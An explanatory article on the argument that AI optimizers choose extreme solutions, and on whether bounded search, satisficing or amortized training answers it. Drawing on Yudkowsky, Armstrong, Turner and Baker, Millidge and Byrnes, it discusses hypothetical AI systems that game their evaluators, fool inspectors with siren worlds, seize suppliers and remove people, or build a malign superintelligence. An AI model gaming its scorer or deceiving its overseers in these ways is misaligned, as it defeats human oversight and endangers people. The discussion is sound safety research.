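# Bounded search as an objection to extreme-solution arguments about AI optimizers

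## The argument from extreme solutions, and the objection to it

An optimizer is a system that chooses among possible actions by how well each one scores on some measure. Much of the worry about advanced AI rests on the claim that if the measure is slightly wrong, a powerful optimizer will do something bizarre and harmful because that action scores highest. One objection is that no real system evaluates every possible action. It examines a handful of plans, or stops at the first one that is good enough, so it rarely finds the bizarre ones. Researchers disagree about how much safety this provides, if any.

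An agent's option space is everything it could do in a situation, including whole sequences of actions. The objective is the score by which the agent, or the process that trains it, ranks those options. The argmax is the highest-scoring option in the whole option space. A proxy is an objective that stands in for what people want but matches it imperfectly, as exam results stand in for learning. An extreme solution is an option that scores very high on the objective and is very different from anything the designers had in mind.

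### Why the highest score lies at an edge

Suppose a clinic has 100 hours of staff time a week to divide between treating patients (t hours), cleaning (c hours) and keeping records (r hours). Staff see two patients in each hour of treatment. The director tells a scheduling program to maximize the number of patients seen. The option space is every split in which t, c and r are not negative and t + c + r is at most 100, and the objective is 2t.

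If a schedule includes an hour of cleaning, the program can move that hour to treatment and gain two patients, and each further hour moved gains two more. So the only schedule it can't improve is t = 100, c = 0, r = 0, which treats 200 patients a week in a filthy clinic with no records. The objective doesn't penalize cleaning, but cleaning goes to zero because it uses hours that would score more if spent on treatment.

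Adding cleaning to the objective still produces an extreme schedule. If the director changes the score to 2t + c, an hour of treatment earns more than an hour of cleaning, so the program's choice doesn't change. If she raises the weight on cleaning to 3, the program schedules 100 hours of cleaning and no treatment. Linear problems generally behave this way because their possible solutions form a solid with flat faces, and a linear score over such a solid reaches its maximum at a corner. This result is known as the fundamental theorem of linear programming. *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, a page in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the theorem and adds that something similar tends to hold in practice, since many optimization problems resemble linear ones.

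That addition is a rule of thumb with exceptions. If extra hours of treatment and of cleaning both brought diminishing returns, and the objective counted both, the best schedule could well be a sensible mixture. But diminishing returns don't protect time for record-keeping, which the objective leaves out. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that when a system optimizes a function of n variables and the objective depends on only some of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the result highly undesirable.

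Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a version of the observation that does not assume linearity. In their model the world has several attributes, people want more of each, and a shared resource limit means that more of one leaves less for the others. A robot raises its score on a proxy that includes only some of the attributes. If this process settles, it does so with every omitted attribute at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

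Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The best outcome for people is 5 of each, a total of 20. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, optimizing the proxy yields about 7.1 of each of those two and none of the others, a total of 14.1. The loss grows if the unmentioned attributes can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing the proxy pushes welfare below any given level, provided an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. The result requires that endless growth in one good cannot make up for endless loss in another.

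The argument also requires the robot to keep going until it maximizes the proxy, or to keep increasing it without limit. In the recommendation example, total welfare rises at first, levels off and only then falls, so a robot that stopped early would have done some good.

In some settings, a very small error in the proxy is enough to make optimizing it go badly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a small model in which an agent can either hold on to a useful means or go on to the goal it serves. Reaching the goal gives a large reward M, but the agent then spends a very long time back in an ordinary state. If the proxy also gives a reward of M/20 for each step spent holding on to the means, staying there gives a higher average reward than reaching the goal occasionally, so the policy with the highest proxy score never goes on to the goal. This result depends on the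 long delay, and the same error would do less damage if the agent could return to the goal quickly.

### The cauldron and edge instantiation

The standard illustration comes from the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. In *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a talk by Nate Soares, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Mickey does this by writing a program. The score is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The program estimates each action's expected score, which here is the probability that the cauldron is full. It then picks an action with a high expected score, and the broom floods the workshop.

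Part of the trouble is that the broom's score omits things Mickey cares about. Soares writes out a fragment of Mickey's own scoring, which includes minus 10 for a flooded workshop, minus a million for a death "and a whole lot more". The other part is uncertainty. Once the broom has filled the cauldron, its program may put the probability of "full" at only 99.9%, because the cauldron could have a leak or "full" could mean slightly above the brim. Another pail raises that probability slightly, and nothing in the score counts against adding it. The program therefore never reaches a point where more effort is worth nothing, even though the task seems to have an end.

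The same thing can happen with any modest target in an uncertain world. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* begins by doubting Russell's observation: an AI that maximizes widgets has reason to take over the world's industry, but one that aims for exactly 15 widgets could apparently just run an efficient factory. Score it by the squared distance from the target, −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets. The expected score then splits into two parts:

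expected score = −variance(v) − (average(v) − 15)²

An ordinary factory that averages 15 widgets brings the second part to zero. The variance remains, and minimizing it is an extreme goal even though the target for the average is ordinary. The AI can always reduce the variance a little more by adding spare capacity, taking control of its suppliers, and eventually removing people who might interfere.

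Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Edge instantiation*, gave this name to the general tendency of the highest-scoring option to be an extreme solution. He hypothesized that this happens with most of the objectives people might write down or teach. He thinks the problem is hard to patch. If the agent in the cauldron story is forbidden to move more than 50 kilograms, it builds helpers that carry the water instead, because the best of the remaining options is also extreme. He also argues that satisficing (taking an option that meets a set standard instead of looking for the best) does not get rid of the problem.

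Selection by score pushes in a particular direction, away from the examples that people had in mind, which makes it a different problem from ambiguous instructions. Yudkowsky's other example shows the difference. Bill Hibbard once suggested giving AIs the goal of making humans smile, which a system could learn from pictures of smiling people. If the goal were merely vague, the system might settle on some random thing that counts as a smile, and with luck a decent one. A maximizer would instead choose whatever produces the most smiles. Smaller smiles leave room for more of them, so the argmax is a universe full of microscopic smiley faces.

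Yudkowsky says the argument rests on two premises, that a capable system can pursue an objective without caring what its makers meant by it, and that human values are too complicated for anyone to write down in full. Someone who rejects either premise can reject the argument without an objection about search. Yudkowsky also expects the problem to grow as systems become more capable. An agent with few options may find that pleasing people is the best available way to get smiles, then change its behaviour when better ways become available. On this view, a weaker system's good behaviour is poor evidence that a stronger one will behave well.

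### Base distributions, best-of-n and KL divergence

The objective and the option space determine the argmax, but an agent's behavior also depends on which options it considers. Its base distribution gives the probability that it would come up with each option before any selection by score. For example, a language model produces each possible answer to a given question with some probability.

The simplest way to add selection is best-of-n, which draws n options from the base distribution, scores them and takes the one with the highest score. With n = 1 there is no selection. As n grows, the choice approaches the best option that the base distribution can produce. Engineers use the method on language models because it is simple and works well, and it is convenient for theory because a single number, n, sets the amount of search.

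A measure of how far selection has moved the agent from its starting habits is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Let p(y) be the probability of option y in the base distribution and q(y) its probability after selection. Then

D(q‖p) = Σ q(y) · log( q(y) / p(y) )

where the sum runs over all options. For each option one asks how many times likelier selection has made it, takes the logarithm, and averages over what the agent now chooses. The result is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Natural logarithms give an answer in nats, logarithms to base 2 an answer in bits, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

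Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, use a case with two options. A model gives a good answer or a bad one, each with probability 1/2. Best-of-2 returns the bad answer only when both draws are bad, which has probability 1/4. So p is (0.5, 0.5), q is (0.75, 0.25), and the divergence is 0.75 · ln(1.5) + 0.25 · ln(0.5) = 0.304 − 0.173 = 0.131 nats, or about 0.19 bits. With ten draws, the probability of returning the bad answer falls to 1/1,024 and the divergence is 0.685 nats. However many draws one takes, the divergence can never exceed 0.693 nats (one bit), which is its value for a model that always gives the good answer.

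Researchers had commonly calculated the divergence of best-of-n as ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, which gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is an upper bound. It can be far too high when there are few options, as here, but it is close to the true value when each option is so improbable that n draws hardly ever repeat one.

### The objection

In steps, the argument from extreme solutions looks like this:

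1. The agent ranks its options by a proxy.
2. It chooses the argmax of the proxy, or something close to it.
3. The argmax of a proxy tends to be an extreme solution.
4. So the agent tends to choose extreme solutions.

People who raise this objection accept that the argmax is usually extreme but deny that real agents choose anything near it. Any moderately complex situation offers more options than a computer could evaluate, so every real agent does bounded search, choosing after it has examined only some of the options. One version of the objection concerns when an agent stops searching. Deliberation takes time and energy, and an agent with a good enough plan may do better to act on it than to keep looking for a stranger one. Another version concerns which plans an agent considers. An agent does not sample evenly from everything physically possible. It thinks of typical plans, and if what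 comes to mind is fetching a bucket, it never evaluates flooding the workshop. An agent can have one of these limits without the other, since it might search for a very long time among ordinary plans, or stop after three plans, one of which is monstrous. In best-of-n terms, stopping early keeps n small, while thinking of typical plans means that the base distribution gives extreme solutions very little probability. If an extreme plan turns up once in a million draws, an agent that considers ten plans per decision will encounter one about once in 100,000 decisions.

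Proponents and critics of the argument agree that real search is limited, but they disagree about what follows. Soares calls the broom's procedure "sorta-argmax" because there may not be time to evaluate every action, and he expects trouble anyway. Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, and Garrett Baker describe brute-force search over all plans as a misleading idealization of agency.

Some people think limits on search protect us because real agents consider too few options, or options too ordinary, to reach the dangerous extremes. Others disagree, arguing that a search can cover far less than the whole option space and still end at an extreme. An intermediate view is that limits protect us only if designers build them in on purpose. Yudkowsky lists agents with such deliberate limits among the possible solutions, though he regards their design as an open problem. One candidate is the quantilizer,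 which picks at random from the top fraction of its base distribution instead of taking the best option.

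## The case that real agents look at too few options to reach the extremes

Economists argued about limited search long before AI researchers did. Traditional economic theory assumed that a person knows all the options, knows what each would lead to and can work out which is best. Herbert Simon wrote in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that there was "a complete lack of evidence" that people make these computations, or could make them, in choices of any complexity. He wanted a theory of choice for agents with the information and computing power that people and other organisms actually have. He later called this bounded rationality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*.

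### Simon's agent that stops when satisfied

Simon separated the options open to an agent from the smaller set it considers. His agent sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones rather than ranking them all, and the dividing line is its aspiration level. It examines options one at a time and takes the first satisfactory one.

Simon's example is a man selling a house who would be content with anything over $15,000. He would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, but the offers may come one at a time, and he has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. A chess player who finds a forced mate usually plays it without checking whether another move also forces mate. In a second paper, from 1956, Simon used the word "satisfice" for this kind of choice.

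Such an agent can get by with very little search. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10^24 legal variations. He tried his procedure on two positions and had to examine fewer than 100 variations in each, or less than one in 10^22.

He also pointed out that a planner can make a maximization problem easier by asking only for a plan that meets a minimum. In the clinic example, suppose the director asks for at least 120 patients a week instead of as many as possible. Any schedule with 60 or more hours of treatment meets that minimum. A program that picked evenly at random among those schedules would, on average, give 70 hours to treatment and 10 each to cleaning and records, with 10 left over. The clinic would get some cleaning even though the director never mentioned it. But a program that happened to try 100 hours of treatment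 first would stop there, since 200 patients also meets the minimum.

Simon suggested, as "a vague principle", that an agent's aspiration level rises when it finds satisfactory options easily and falls when it has trouble finding them. His house seller, for example, starts with a high price and adjusts it after seeing what people offer. This complicates relying on satisficing for safety, because a very capable AI would find satisfactory plans easily and might keep raising its standard. But Simon also described an adjustment that works the other way, in which an agent that easily finds something satisfactory may consider fewer options next time, and one that can't find anything may consider more.

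Looking at more options doesn't always lead to more extreme ones. Simon gave some students and friends a problem in which one choice would lead to either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to compute the odds. They disliked it so much that they tried to avoid this extreme by inventing alternatives the problem didn't allow, with results that depended less on chance.

People also search more when they could lose something. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2016), in *How the threat of losses makes people explore more than the promise of gains*, analysed repeated choices by 198 people and found that 63% switched between options more often when facing losses, while 35% switched more often when facing gains. In earlier work with a colleague, they had found that people sampled gambles that could bring losses about 25% more than gambles that could bring gains. The amount of search therefore varies, but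 these changes are tiny compared with the gap between 100 chess variations and 10^24.

Simon's account is about people, and he said he relied on casual observation, but he thought his definitions might help in designing computers for problems too large to solve by brute force. The objection to extreme-solution arguments extends his account to advanced AI. A faster machine can examine more plans than a person, but the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length.

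### How often a few draws include a harmful option

It is easy to put a number on the protection. Suppose that each plan an agent thinks of has probability p of being harmful, and that the agent uses best-of-n with independent draws. One plan is harmless with probability 1 − p, so all n are harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. The agent can choose a harmful plan only if it has drawn at least one. Therefore

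P(harmful choice) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^n ≤ np

The last step holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, which here is np.

Suppose each plan an agent draws has a probability p of being harmful, and p is one in a billion. If the agent considers n plans, it chooses a harmful one with probability at most np. That limit is one in 200 million for five plans and one in 1,000 for a million plans. For a billion plans, the limit is 1, which rules nothing out, and the agent has about a 63% chance of drawing at least one harmful plan.

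This calculation doesn't depend on the plans' scores. Even if a harmful plan scored a million times higher than any other, an agent that considers five plans would almost never choose it, though an agent that examined every plan certainly would. The objection therefore has force even if the argmax is harmful. The limit np also holds if the draws are correlated, for example because all five plans are variations on one idea, as long as each is harmful with probability at most p.

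p is hard to know, and one in a billion is only an illustration. If 1% of the plans that occur to an agent are harmful, drawing five plans gives it up to a 4.9% chance of choosing a harmful one. An agent may also improve its best plan so far instead of starting from scratch each time. The probability of a harmful plan can then rise from one step to the next, in which case a p measured on the agent's first ideas would be too low for its later ones.

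The risk also adds up over many decisions. If p is one in a billion, a system that considers five plans per decision and makes 100 million decisions a day could make a harmful choice about once every two days. That rate might be tolerable if the harmful plans waste money, but not if one of them could be irreversible.

### Siren worlds

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2014 that searching through all possible futures for the best-looking one is dangerous, and that a limited search would go better. He began by imagining an evil superintelligent AI confined to a single task, designing possible future worlds for people to inspect. If people approve of a world, it becomes real. The AI has to be honest in everything else, so it can do harm only by choosing which worlds to show.

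Armstrong expected the AI to design what he called a siren world, which people would find irresistible on inspection but which would be full of suffering they failed to notice. A whole future is far more complicated than any inspection of it, so the AI would have plenty of room to hide things.

The argument also works without the evil AI. If siren worlds are possible, a search through all possible worlds could find one that nobody had designed. Armstrong thought the search might also end at a marketing world, his name for a world that has no deliberately hidden evil but has whatever features would most impress the inspectors.

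He argued that marketing worlds are likely to be bad, because people in a really good world wouldn't spend all their time announcing their happiness in case somebody was watching. He imagined two superintelligences competing on a measure of happiness that both know in advance. One looks after independent, happy people, and the other controls human-like puppets. The second would probably win, because its puppets can display any feeling on command.

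Armstrong considered several ways of searching less:

- People could set a standard such as "that's pretty cool" and choose at random among the worlds that meet it. He expected siren and marketing worlds to be rare among these, because they have to meet very specific conditions.
- They could draw a thousand worlds at random and take the best. This would almost certainly avoid the siren worlds, but it would probably miss the good ones too. He guessed that finding a good world would take at least a trillion draws.
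- They could take the first acceptable world they came across. A commenter suggested this, and Armstrong agreed that it was better than taking the best of a thousand.
- They could consider only the worlds that would result from 25 yes-or-no decisions about the future of humanity. That gives 2^25 worlds, or about 33 million.

Thirty-three million random worlds would be very unlikely to include a good one. But these worlds would come from decisions that people picked because they thought they mattered, so Armstrong expected an acceptable outcome to be much more likely among them. He added that if one of the decisions is whether to switch on a particular AI, that AI must not itself be trying to produce the world that scores best on inspection, or the small search would contain a large one.

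In the comments, he gave an example in which one world in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world. He suggested drawing 10^101 or 10^102 worlds and taking the best. With 10^101 draws, the expected number of acceptable worlds is 10, and the chance of finding none is about 1 in 22,000. The chance of finding a siren or marketing world is at most the number of draws times the chance per draw, which is 1 in 10^19. A search of 10^120 draws would probably find one and select it.

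No computer could evaluate 10^101 worlds, so the numbers only illustrate how the argument works. n has a safe range if acceptable worlds are much more common than dangerous ones. In Armstrong's example they are 10^20 times as common, which makes the range enormous. If one world in 1,000 were acceptable and one in 10,000 dangerous, 3,000 draws would give a 95% chance of including an acceptable world and a 26% chance of including a dangerous one. Taking the first world that passes inspection would do better here, because the chance of a dangerous one would be about 1 in 11 however long the search took.

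One commenter thought that dangerous worlds might well be more common than good ones, because an AI with almost the right goals could produce a world that looks like a siren world, and it is easier to get an AI's goals almost right than exactly right. In that case, most of the worlds that pass inspection would be bad, and neither stopping the search early nor choosing at random among them would help.

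Another commenter doubted that a lower standard helps. In the commenter's argument, A is what people really want and B is the measure they use for inspection. The world with the highest B probably doesn't have the highest A, but it may still have at least as much A as a typical acceptable world. Lowering the standard admits some worlds that are better than the top scorer and some that are worse. If A and B are unrelated among the acceptable worlds, choosing the highest B gives the same A on average as choosing at random. If B is the best available estimate of A, the world with the highest B still looks like the best choice.

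Armstrong accepted this, but replied that his case rests on the further argument that getting more of B uses up effort that could have gone into A. If A is apples and B is bananas, the world with the most bananas probably has no apples. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume the same kind of trade-off when they give their robot limited resources. The trade-off isn't universal, though. One commenter thought that a world chosen for its low abortion rate would probably do well on some related things that nobody had asked for. So stopping early is useful when the measure and the things it omits compete for the same resources, at least near the top of the range, but it could be a waste when they increase together.

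The commenter who defended the highest B also noticed that Armstrong's 25 decisions benefit from sampling realistic futures. These are futures that people might bring about, and people mostly act on human wants, so the sample carries some information about A that B leaves out. On this account, the improvement comes from the base distribution, and a low standard would add little to it.

Some readers disliked the whole approach. One was horrified by the idea of pursuing a goal less effectively because it is known to be wrong in some important way. Paul Christiano, whose proposal for defining good outcomes had prompted Armstrong's argument, replied that he had used brute-force search only to find formal descriptions of physics and human brains, and had never suggested using it to find good worlds. He saw no clear reason to make the search more powerful than the process that evaluates its results.

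### Turner and Baker's two children

In 2022, Turner and Baker rejected brute-force search as a model of agency. If a plan can be any long sequence of actions, some plans will get high scores by fooling whatever does the scoring. They acknowledged that brute-force search has some appeal. With everyday plans, if checking one more takes no effort, you lose nothing by checking it, because you can ignore it if it is worse than the plans you have.

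Suppose an AI ranks plans for making diamonds by what a group of enhanced humans would conclude after studying each plan for 5,000 years. Turner and Baker argue that some possible plan would damage the judges' minds and lead them to give it an enormous score. More generally, every scoring method has errors, and picking the highest score favors plans whose errors raise their scores. This bias, which decision theorists call the optimizer's curse, gets worse as the agent compares more plans.

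Turner and Baker explain the alternative with a story about a mother whose son is misbehaving at school. Suppose she could choose what he cares about. She could make him care about doing whatever she would rate as working hard and behaving well, or she could make him care about working hard and behaving well. Turner and Baker call the first boy evaluation-child and the second value-child.

At first, both boys behave well. Then evaluation-child gets better at predicting his mother's ratings. She has a crush on the gym teacher, so she rates plans that involve the teacher slightly too high, and he starts spending time with the teacher instead of working. When he becomes far more intelligent, he studies her judgment for flaws. He might discover that a strange pattern of scribbles on a blackboard would get a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9.

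Value-child becomes just as intelligent, but he has no reason to look for that pattern, because drawing it wouldn't involve any hard work. He judges his plans, and may judge some wrongly, but he isn't trying to get a high rating.

Turner and Baker think that ordinary choices are mostly like this. Someone choosing among three research directions for the next month might pass over the best one because they were in a bad mood when they considered it. That mistake would be unfortunate but not fatal. The optimizer's curse applies to three options as well as to a trillion, but the errors among three sensible options are likely to be small.

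In a follow-up essay, Turner argued that a reflective agent would turn down an offer of exhaustive search, partly because the agent would waste computation on finding plans that fool it and on defending itself against them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a related problem that the statistician Leonard Savage had noticed in the theory of rational choice. Under that theory, a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π ought to compute that digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize.

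Turner's other reason is that some thoughts are dangerous to have. An agent that can plan what to think about next would not choose to spend an hour imagining something designed to manipulate it, so it would exclude that part of the option space from its search.

A commenter objected that value-child could still do something terrible. For example, value-child might read some popular neuroscience, decide that brain surgery would make him more hardworking, and ask a friend to operate. Turner agreed this could happen, but argued that value-child doesn't look for such plans and would want to avoid them, whereas an agent that cares only about its score seeks them out.

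Turner's version of the objection depends heavily on what the agent wants. Value-child avoids plans that would deceive him because being deceived would interfere with his goals. Evaluation-child has no such reason, since a plan that fools his mother's judgment is a success for him. He might still stop searching to save time, but he would be glad to find the scribbles. Even value-child can avoid a misleading line of thought only if he can tell roughly where it leads before he follows it.

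Turner and Baker also doubt that satisficing, one proposed way to weaken an optimizer, would make a system safe if its aim is to get a high score. If the system picks at random among all plans that meet a high threshold for the number of diamonds produced, they think it may well pick one that involves building a malign superintelligence.

The argument relies on counting plans. Suppose all plans have the same length, with 10 possible commands at each step. Evaluation-child could fool his mother himself, or he could write a program that builds an AI to do it. If writing the program takes 20 fewer commands, the 20 leftover steps can contain anything, so there are 10^20 times as many plans of that kind. A plan chosen at random from the top-rated ones would almost always build the AI.

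Armstrong expected most acceptable worlds to be fine, while Turner and Baker expect many high-scoring plans to be disastrous. Their expectations differ because they have different standards and different ways of coming up with options in mind. Armstrong's standard is modest, and he prefers futures that could realistically come about. Turner and Baker consider a high threshold and every possible sequence of commands, most of which no person would think of. Plans to build a malign superintelligence could be common among those sequences but very rare among the ideas that occur to an agent with ordinary habits of thought.

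Turner and Baker raise the same issue about quantilizers. The designers would have to choose a base distribution and a fraction of it to sample from, and if the distribution is uniform over plans, there may be no fraction in which most plans produce real diamonds. Turner and Baker would rather avoid building an agent that aims at high scores. They don't object to using scores during training, if the training produces an agent that cares about diamonds.

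## The case that trained systems repeat learned behaviour instead of searching

Turner and Baker wanted scores to shape an agent during training without becoming its goal. Developers already build most AI systems roughly this way. A network learns from examples or rewards, then produces answers in use without ranking alternatives. If such systems mostly repeat what they have learned, the argument from extreme solutions may describe machines that few people are building.

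### Direct and amortized optimization

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (Beren Millidge, 2022) distinguishes two ways a machine can produce good answers. One is direct optimization, which works out a high-scoring option from scratch for each case. For example, a chess program that looks ahead builds a tree of possible moves and replies, estimates how good the resulting positions are, and plays the move that leads to the best of them. It builds a new tree for every move and can search deeper with more time.

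In amortized optimization, developers collect many situations with a good answer to each, and train a network to map situations to answers. The network then answers a new situation in a single pass. Collecting the data and training the network take a lot of work, but that work is done beforehand and spread over every later use, which is why the method is called "amortized".

A commenter on the post suggested a simple way to write this down. In slightly adapted notation, let x be the situation, a an option and S(x, a) its score. A direct optimizer outputs

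argmax over a of S(x, a)

An amortized optimizer is a function f with adjustable parameters φ. Training picks the parameters that give the smallest average error on a dataset D of situations x and answers y:

φ* = argmin over φ of the average of loss(y, f_φ(x)) for (x, y) in D

The system then outputs f_φ*(x). Both lines contain an optimization, but the second one is over before the new situation comes up.

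Suppose the clinic's director replaces her scheduling program with a network trained on 10,000 schedules written by experienced managers. The old program maximized the number of patients and left no time for cleaning. The network produces roughly the schedule a manager would have written, perhaps 65 hours of treatment, 20 of cleaning and 15 of records. It includes cleaning because the managers' schedules did, even though nobody put cleaning in an objective.

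With unlimited computing power, the direct and amortized optimizers would differ even more. The direct optimizer would find the argmax, the option that scores highest, while the amortized one would reach what Millidge calls the Bayes-optimal posterior, the best possible estimate, given its data, of how likely each answer is. The clinic's network would predict managers' choices perfectly, so it would schedule 100 hours of treatment only if managers did.

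Much of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely, also counts as amortized. The reward changes the network during training, but the network doesn't have to use it when acting. Another commenter compared this with best-of-n, which generates several outputs and picks the one with the highest score. Best-of-n is direct optimization and needs extra computation every time it is used. Reinforcement learning on the same score does the extra computation during training, so that a single output is already likely to score well.

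The clinic's network in that comparison was safe because its data came from sensible managers. But if the director instead rewarded it for the number of patients seen, it would learn to schedule 100 hours of treatment, and would then do so instantly, without searching. One reader of Millidge's post argued more generally that developers with a lot of computing power will use it to generate more experience, and that if this experience includes the solutions a direct optimizer would have found, the network learns to produce them.

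### Why staying near the data might be safe

Millidge argued that the difference between direct and amortized optimizers matters for safety, because a direct optimizer with enough computing power can suddenly do something unlike anything it did before. An amortized system can go only as far as its network generalizes, and he thought current networks almost certainly can't generalize arbitrarily far from their training data. He expected their behaviour in new situations to stay close to their earlier behaviour, and their abilities to grow with steeply diminishing returns instead of sudden jumps.

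In best-of-n terms, such a system takes one draw from its base distribution, so its safety depends on what training put into that distribution. Millidge argued that if the data make harmful actions very unlikely, more computing power should improve safety, because the network will copy that low probability more accurately. The main remaining danger is misgeneralization, where the network wrongly gives a harmful action a substantial probability. Designers of amortized optimizers can choose the training data as well as the objective, an option that designers of direct optimizers lack.

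Millidge also predicted that people could not learn how to align AI by asking a future GPT model for a textbook on it from the year 2100, as some hoped to do. He thought this could not work even in theory, because the model learns to predict text like its training data, which contains no textbooks from 2100 but plenty of speculation about the future. A better model would write more convincing speculation. It could produce the real solution only by generalizing wrongly, and better models should do that less often.

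Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, make a similar argument about extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would allow everyone to die if they had it. A system that gained such control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human, and training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from a human.

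Cohen and Hutter also answer an objection they trace to Yudkowsky. Predicting people well may require decisions about what to think about next, so an imitator might contain a goal-directed part that makes those decisions and might try to seize resources in order to predict better. They reply that this part's experience includes no case where its choices affected anything outside the computation it belongs to. The simplest account of that experience is that its choices have no outside effects, so it would have no reason to plan any. This is a good reply for a system that only predicts, but it is weaker for an agent that developers train by letting it run programs and use websites, because that agent's experience includes many outside effects.

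### Search inside and around a trained network

Millidge expected advanced AI to be a hybrid that relies mostly on learned responses, rather than a purely amortized system. He raised two complications himself.

Training might produce a network that searches internally. For some problems, searching is the best way to find the right answer, so a network trained to give right answers may learn to search. Developers would then mistake it for an amortized system and overestimate its safety. Millidge considered powerful internal search unlikely in the networks of the time, because a single pass through them has a fixed length and no loops. A commenter replied that nobody knows what kind of network a direct optimizer needs. Another thought that language models must be doing something close to search, since they imitate goal-directed people so well. A third disagreed, because a large enough collection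 of learned rules of thumb could look goal-directed without any search.

The other complication is that people do both, handling familiar tasks out of habit and planning when a task is new and important to them. A commenter on *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a summary of Millidge's post, objected to the whole distinction between direct and amortized optimization on similar grounds. MuZero, a game-playing program, for example, consists of learned networks and still plans ahead with them. The commenter regarded amortized optimization as one tool for choosing actions that lead to an outcome. Millidge had said much the same about AlphaGo, in which a learned network proposes promising moves and a search examines them.

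This matters for the objection about typical plans. A learned network that suggests only ordinary plans limits the search to them, but it also removes the main obstacle to deep search, the enormous number of pointless options.

Language models can also search by writing. Each word a model produces becomes part of the input for the next, which supplies the loop that a single pass lacks. Millidge called step-by-step reasoning in text a very basic form of direct optimization, and models now do much more of it. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Its answers to competition problems grew from about 3,250 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 6,500, and it wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per answer, up from 0.3. A model that stops, checks a step and tries another approach is examining options in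 the case at hand, although far fewer than a chess program does.

### Amodei's criticism and a reply

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, criticized the classic picture's hidden assumption that AI models must pursue "a single, coherent, narrow goal" and cleanly work out which actions achieve it. He cited findings by Anthropic's researchers that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations and characters from the text they learn from, and that later training mostly selects among these. Later training can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so it doesn't have to derive its methods from the goal alone.

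The number of goals matters less to this criticism than it seems to, because an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of several things can also end up at an extreme, as with the clinic's scheduling program. The point about methods matters more. A model that has learned how a competent engineer fixes a bug may never consider the odd plans that a search over all possible actions would find.

Amodei still thought it plausible that some of the many strange behaviours models develop will be persistent and destructive, and he noted that models are becoming more coherent as they take on longer tasks.

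Steven Byrnes replies to this general line of thought in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. He agrees that today's language models aren't ruthless, but he thinks this is because they get nearly all their abilities from imitating people. The only other way he knows for a machine to do impressive things is to search for actions that achieve a goal. He thinks this method is ruthless by default, because it turns "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

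Byrnes then presents a dilemma. If language models always depend on imitation, they will never get far beyond human data, and somebody will eventually build superintelligence another way. If somebody does get them far beyond human data, it will be by adding goal-directed search, and the safety that came from imitation will disappear. He expects the first. In either case, we can learn little about the systems he fears from evidence that current models are humanlike.

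His critics in the comments doubted that the choice is so stark. People invent things by pursuing goals, yet most aren't ruthless, so a model that imitated people well enough might learn both their way of inventing and their restraint. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment about millions of language models sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years. To make progress, they would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. He argued that only a process based on results could do this reliably for so long, and that it would gradually dilute whatever the models had learned from people.

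### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Experiments bear on Millidge's and Byrnes's claims about how far a trained model can depart from its training data. Developers now commonly take a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, a program checks each result, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this gives the model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably.

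To tell the difference, they measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of solving it at least once, which is the same formula as for drawing at least one harmful plan.

A model with a 1% chance of solving each problem on a single attempt has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of about 92%. Suppose training raises that chance to 90% on half the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest. Pass@1 rises to 45%, but pass@256 falls to 50% because the model can no longer solve half the problems.

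Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models did better on a single attempt after RLVR, but the base models overtook them when each model had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RLVR version when given 128 attempts at each. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

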